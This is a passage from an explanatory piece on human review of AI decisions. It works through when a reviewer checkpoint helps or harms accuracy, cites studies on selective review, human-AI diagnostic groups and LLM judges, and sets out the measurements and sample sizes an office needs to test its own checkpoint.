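The AI's accuracy is an equally poor guide to how well the human-AI team performs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by just 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases, possibly because one system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

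*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* similarly recommends aiming for "efficient complementarity", where the gain in accuracy is large enough to justify the effort. A gain that requires constant monitoring or long deliberation may simply move the work onto the reviewers.

### Alternatives to approving everything

An office can often get better results from the same reviewers by showing them fewer cases. Suppose the original software is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. A reviewer who checks only these cases, correcting 40% of errors and wrongly changing 6% of correct answers as before, fixes 24 errors and introduces about 8. The office gets 916 cases right, compared with 900 for the software alone and 886 when every case is reviewed. The review takes 15 hours instead of 75.

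There is a simple rule for which cases to include. If a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, and an error left in place costs *k* times as much as a spoiled answer, then review pays on any group of cases where the AI's accuracy is below

*ck* / (*ck* + *s*),

ignoring review time. With equal costs, the threshold for this reviewer is 87%. The 200 doubtful cases qualify, because the software gets 70% of them right, and the other 800 don't, because it gets 95% of them right. If an error costs ten times as much as a spoiled answer, the threshold rises to 98.5% and the office should review everything. So the referee's argument about costly errors is sometimes a good argument for full review, provided that the reviewer's catch rate holds up.

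If staff review only the cases where the AI has low confidence, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence, which include some of the worst. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) tests one solution in a simulation of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Staff review the cases the AI flags but also continue ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. In the sensitivity checks, this combined approach brought between 24 and 27 jurisdictions to the target, compared with between 17 and 21 when staff reviewed only flagged cases. The combined approach also depended less on how well the AI detected errors.

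The simulation assumes, without measuring it, that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, or 60% in its pessimistic case. Biro and colleagues' physicians caught errors at about half the pessimistic rate. Their task was harder because nobody had told them where to look, and a flag should help a lot. Still, an agency should measure its own correction rate before relying on the 80%.

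Another option is to collect independent opinions and combine them, so that nobody approves anyone else's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. Adding just one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the result. This fits the theory that synergy needs errors that don't overlap. The AI also can't influence the doctors, since they answer without seeing its answer. However, this method takes a lot of doctors' time, because each one has to work through the whole case.

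*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives a reason for caution about replacing the human reviewer with a second AI to save money. Language models that checked AI-written clinical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than errors, and none of the five kinds of remedy the researchers tried made them usable for detecting omissions in single notes.

The other arrangements with some evidence behind them are dividing the work in advance and, more tentatively, giving reviewers outcome feedback.

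### A minimum test of a checkpoint

Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report completion time, financial cost and the practical consequences of different errors alongside accuracy. An organisation testing its own checkpoint needs at least six measurements. The table gives their values for the 1,000-case example, assuming staff alone would get 700 right.

| Measurement | Result | What the office learns from it |
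|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 700 right | Whether staff need the AI |
| AI alone | 900 right | What it would get without the checkpoint |
| Both together | 886 right | What it gets now |
| Errors caught | 40 of 100 | How much protection the reviewer gives |
| Correct answers spoiled | 54 of 900 | What that protection costs in accuracy |
| Cost | 75 hours of review, plus the harm from each kind of error | Whether the protection is worth its price |

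Leaving out any of these measurements can reverse the conclusion. An office that measured only the first and third would report an 18.6-point gain, and one that counted only the errors caught would report that it had prevented 40 mistakes.

Most of the data are easy to collect. If the software stores its original proposal for each case, the office can score the AI alone and compare its proposals with the final decisions to count the errors staff caught and the correct answers they changed to wrong ones. To score humans alone, the office must send some randomly chosen cases to staff without the AI's answer. The hardest part is establishing the correct answers. When a decision determines what happens next, as with a refused claim, the outcome may not show whether the decision was right, so the office needs experienced people to decide a sample of cases again, more carefully and without seeing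 the AI's proposal or the final decision.

The test also has to be large. Of the 1,000 cases in the example, only the 94 that the reviewer changed can show whether review helps. The reviewer made 40 good changes and 54 bad ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.15). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the office would need about 3,800 cases in total.

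To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch to within about 15 percentage points, an office has to observe around 40 errors. That takes 400 cases if the AI makes one error in every ten, but 40,000 if it makes one in every thousand. When errors are rare, the practical alternative is to plant known errors among the real cases and remove them before they take effect. The planted errors have to be nearly as rare as the real ones, because reviewers who meet one every hour will look harder than they normally would. They should also be the kind of error that reviewers are there to prevent, since a high catch rate for misspelt names is little evidence that they would catch a fatal dose.
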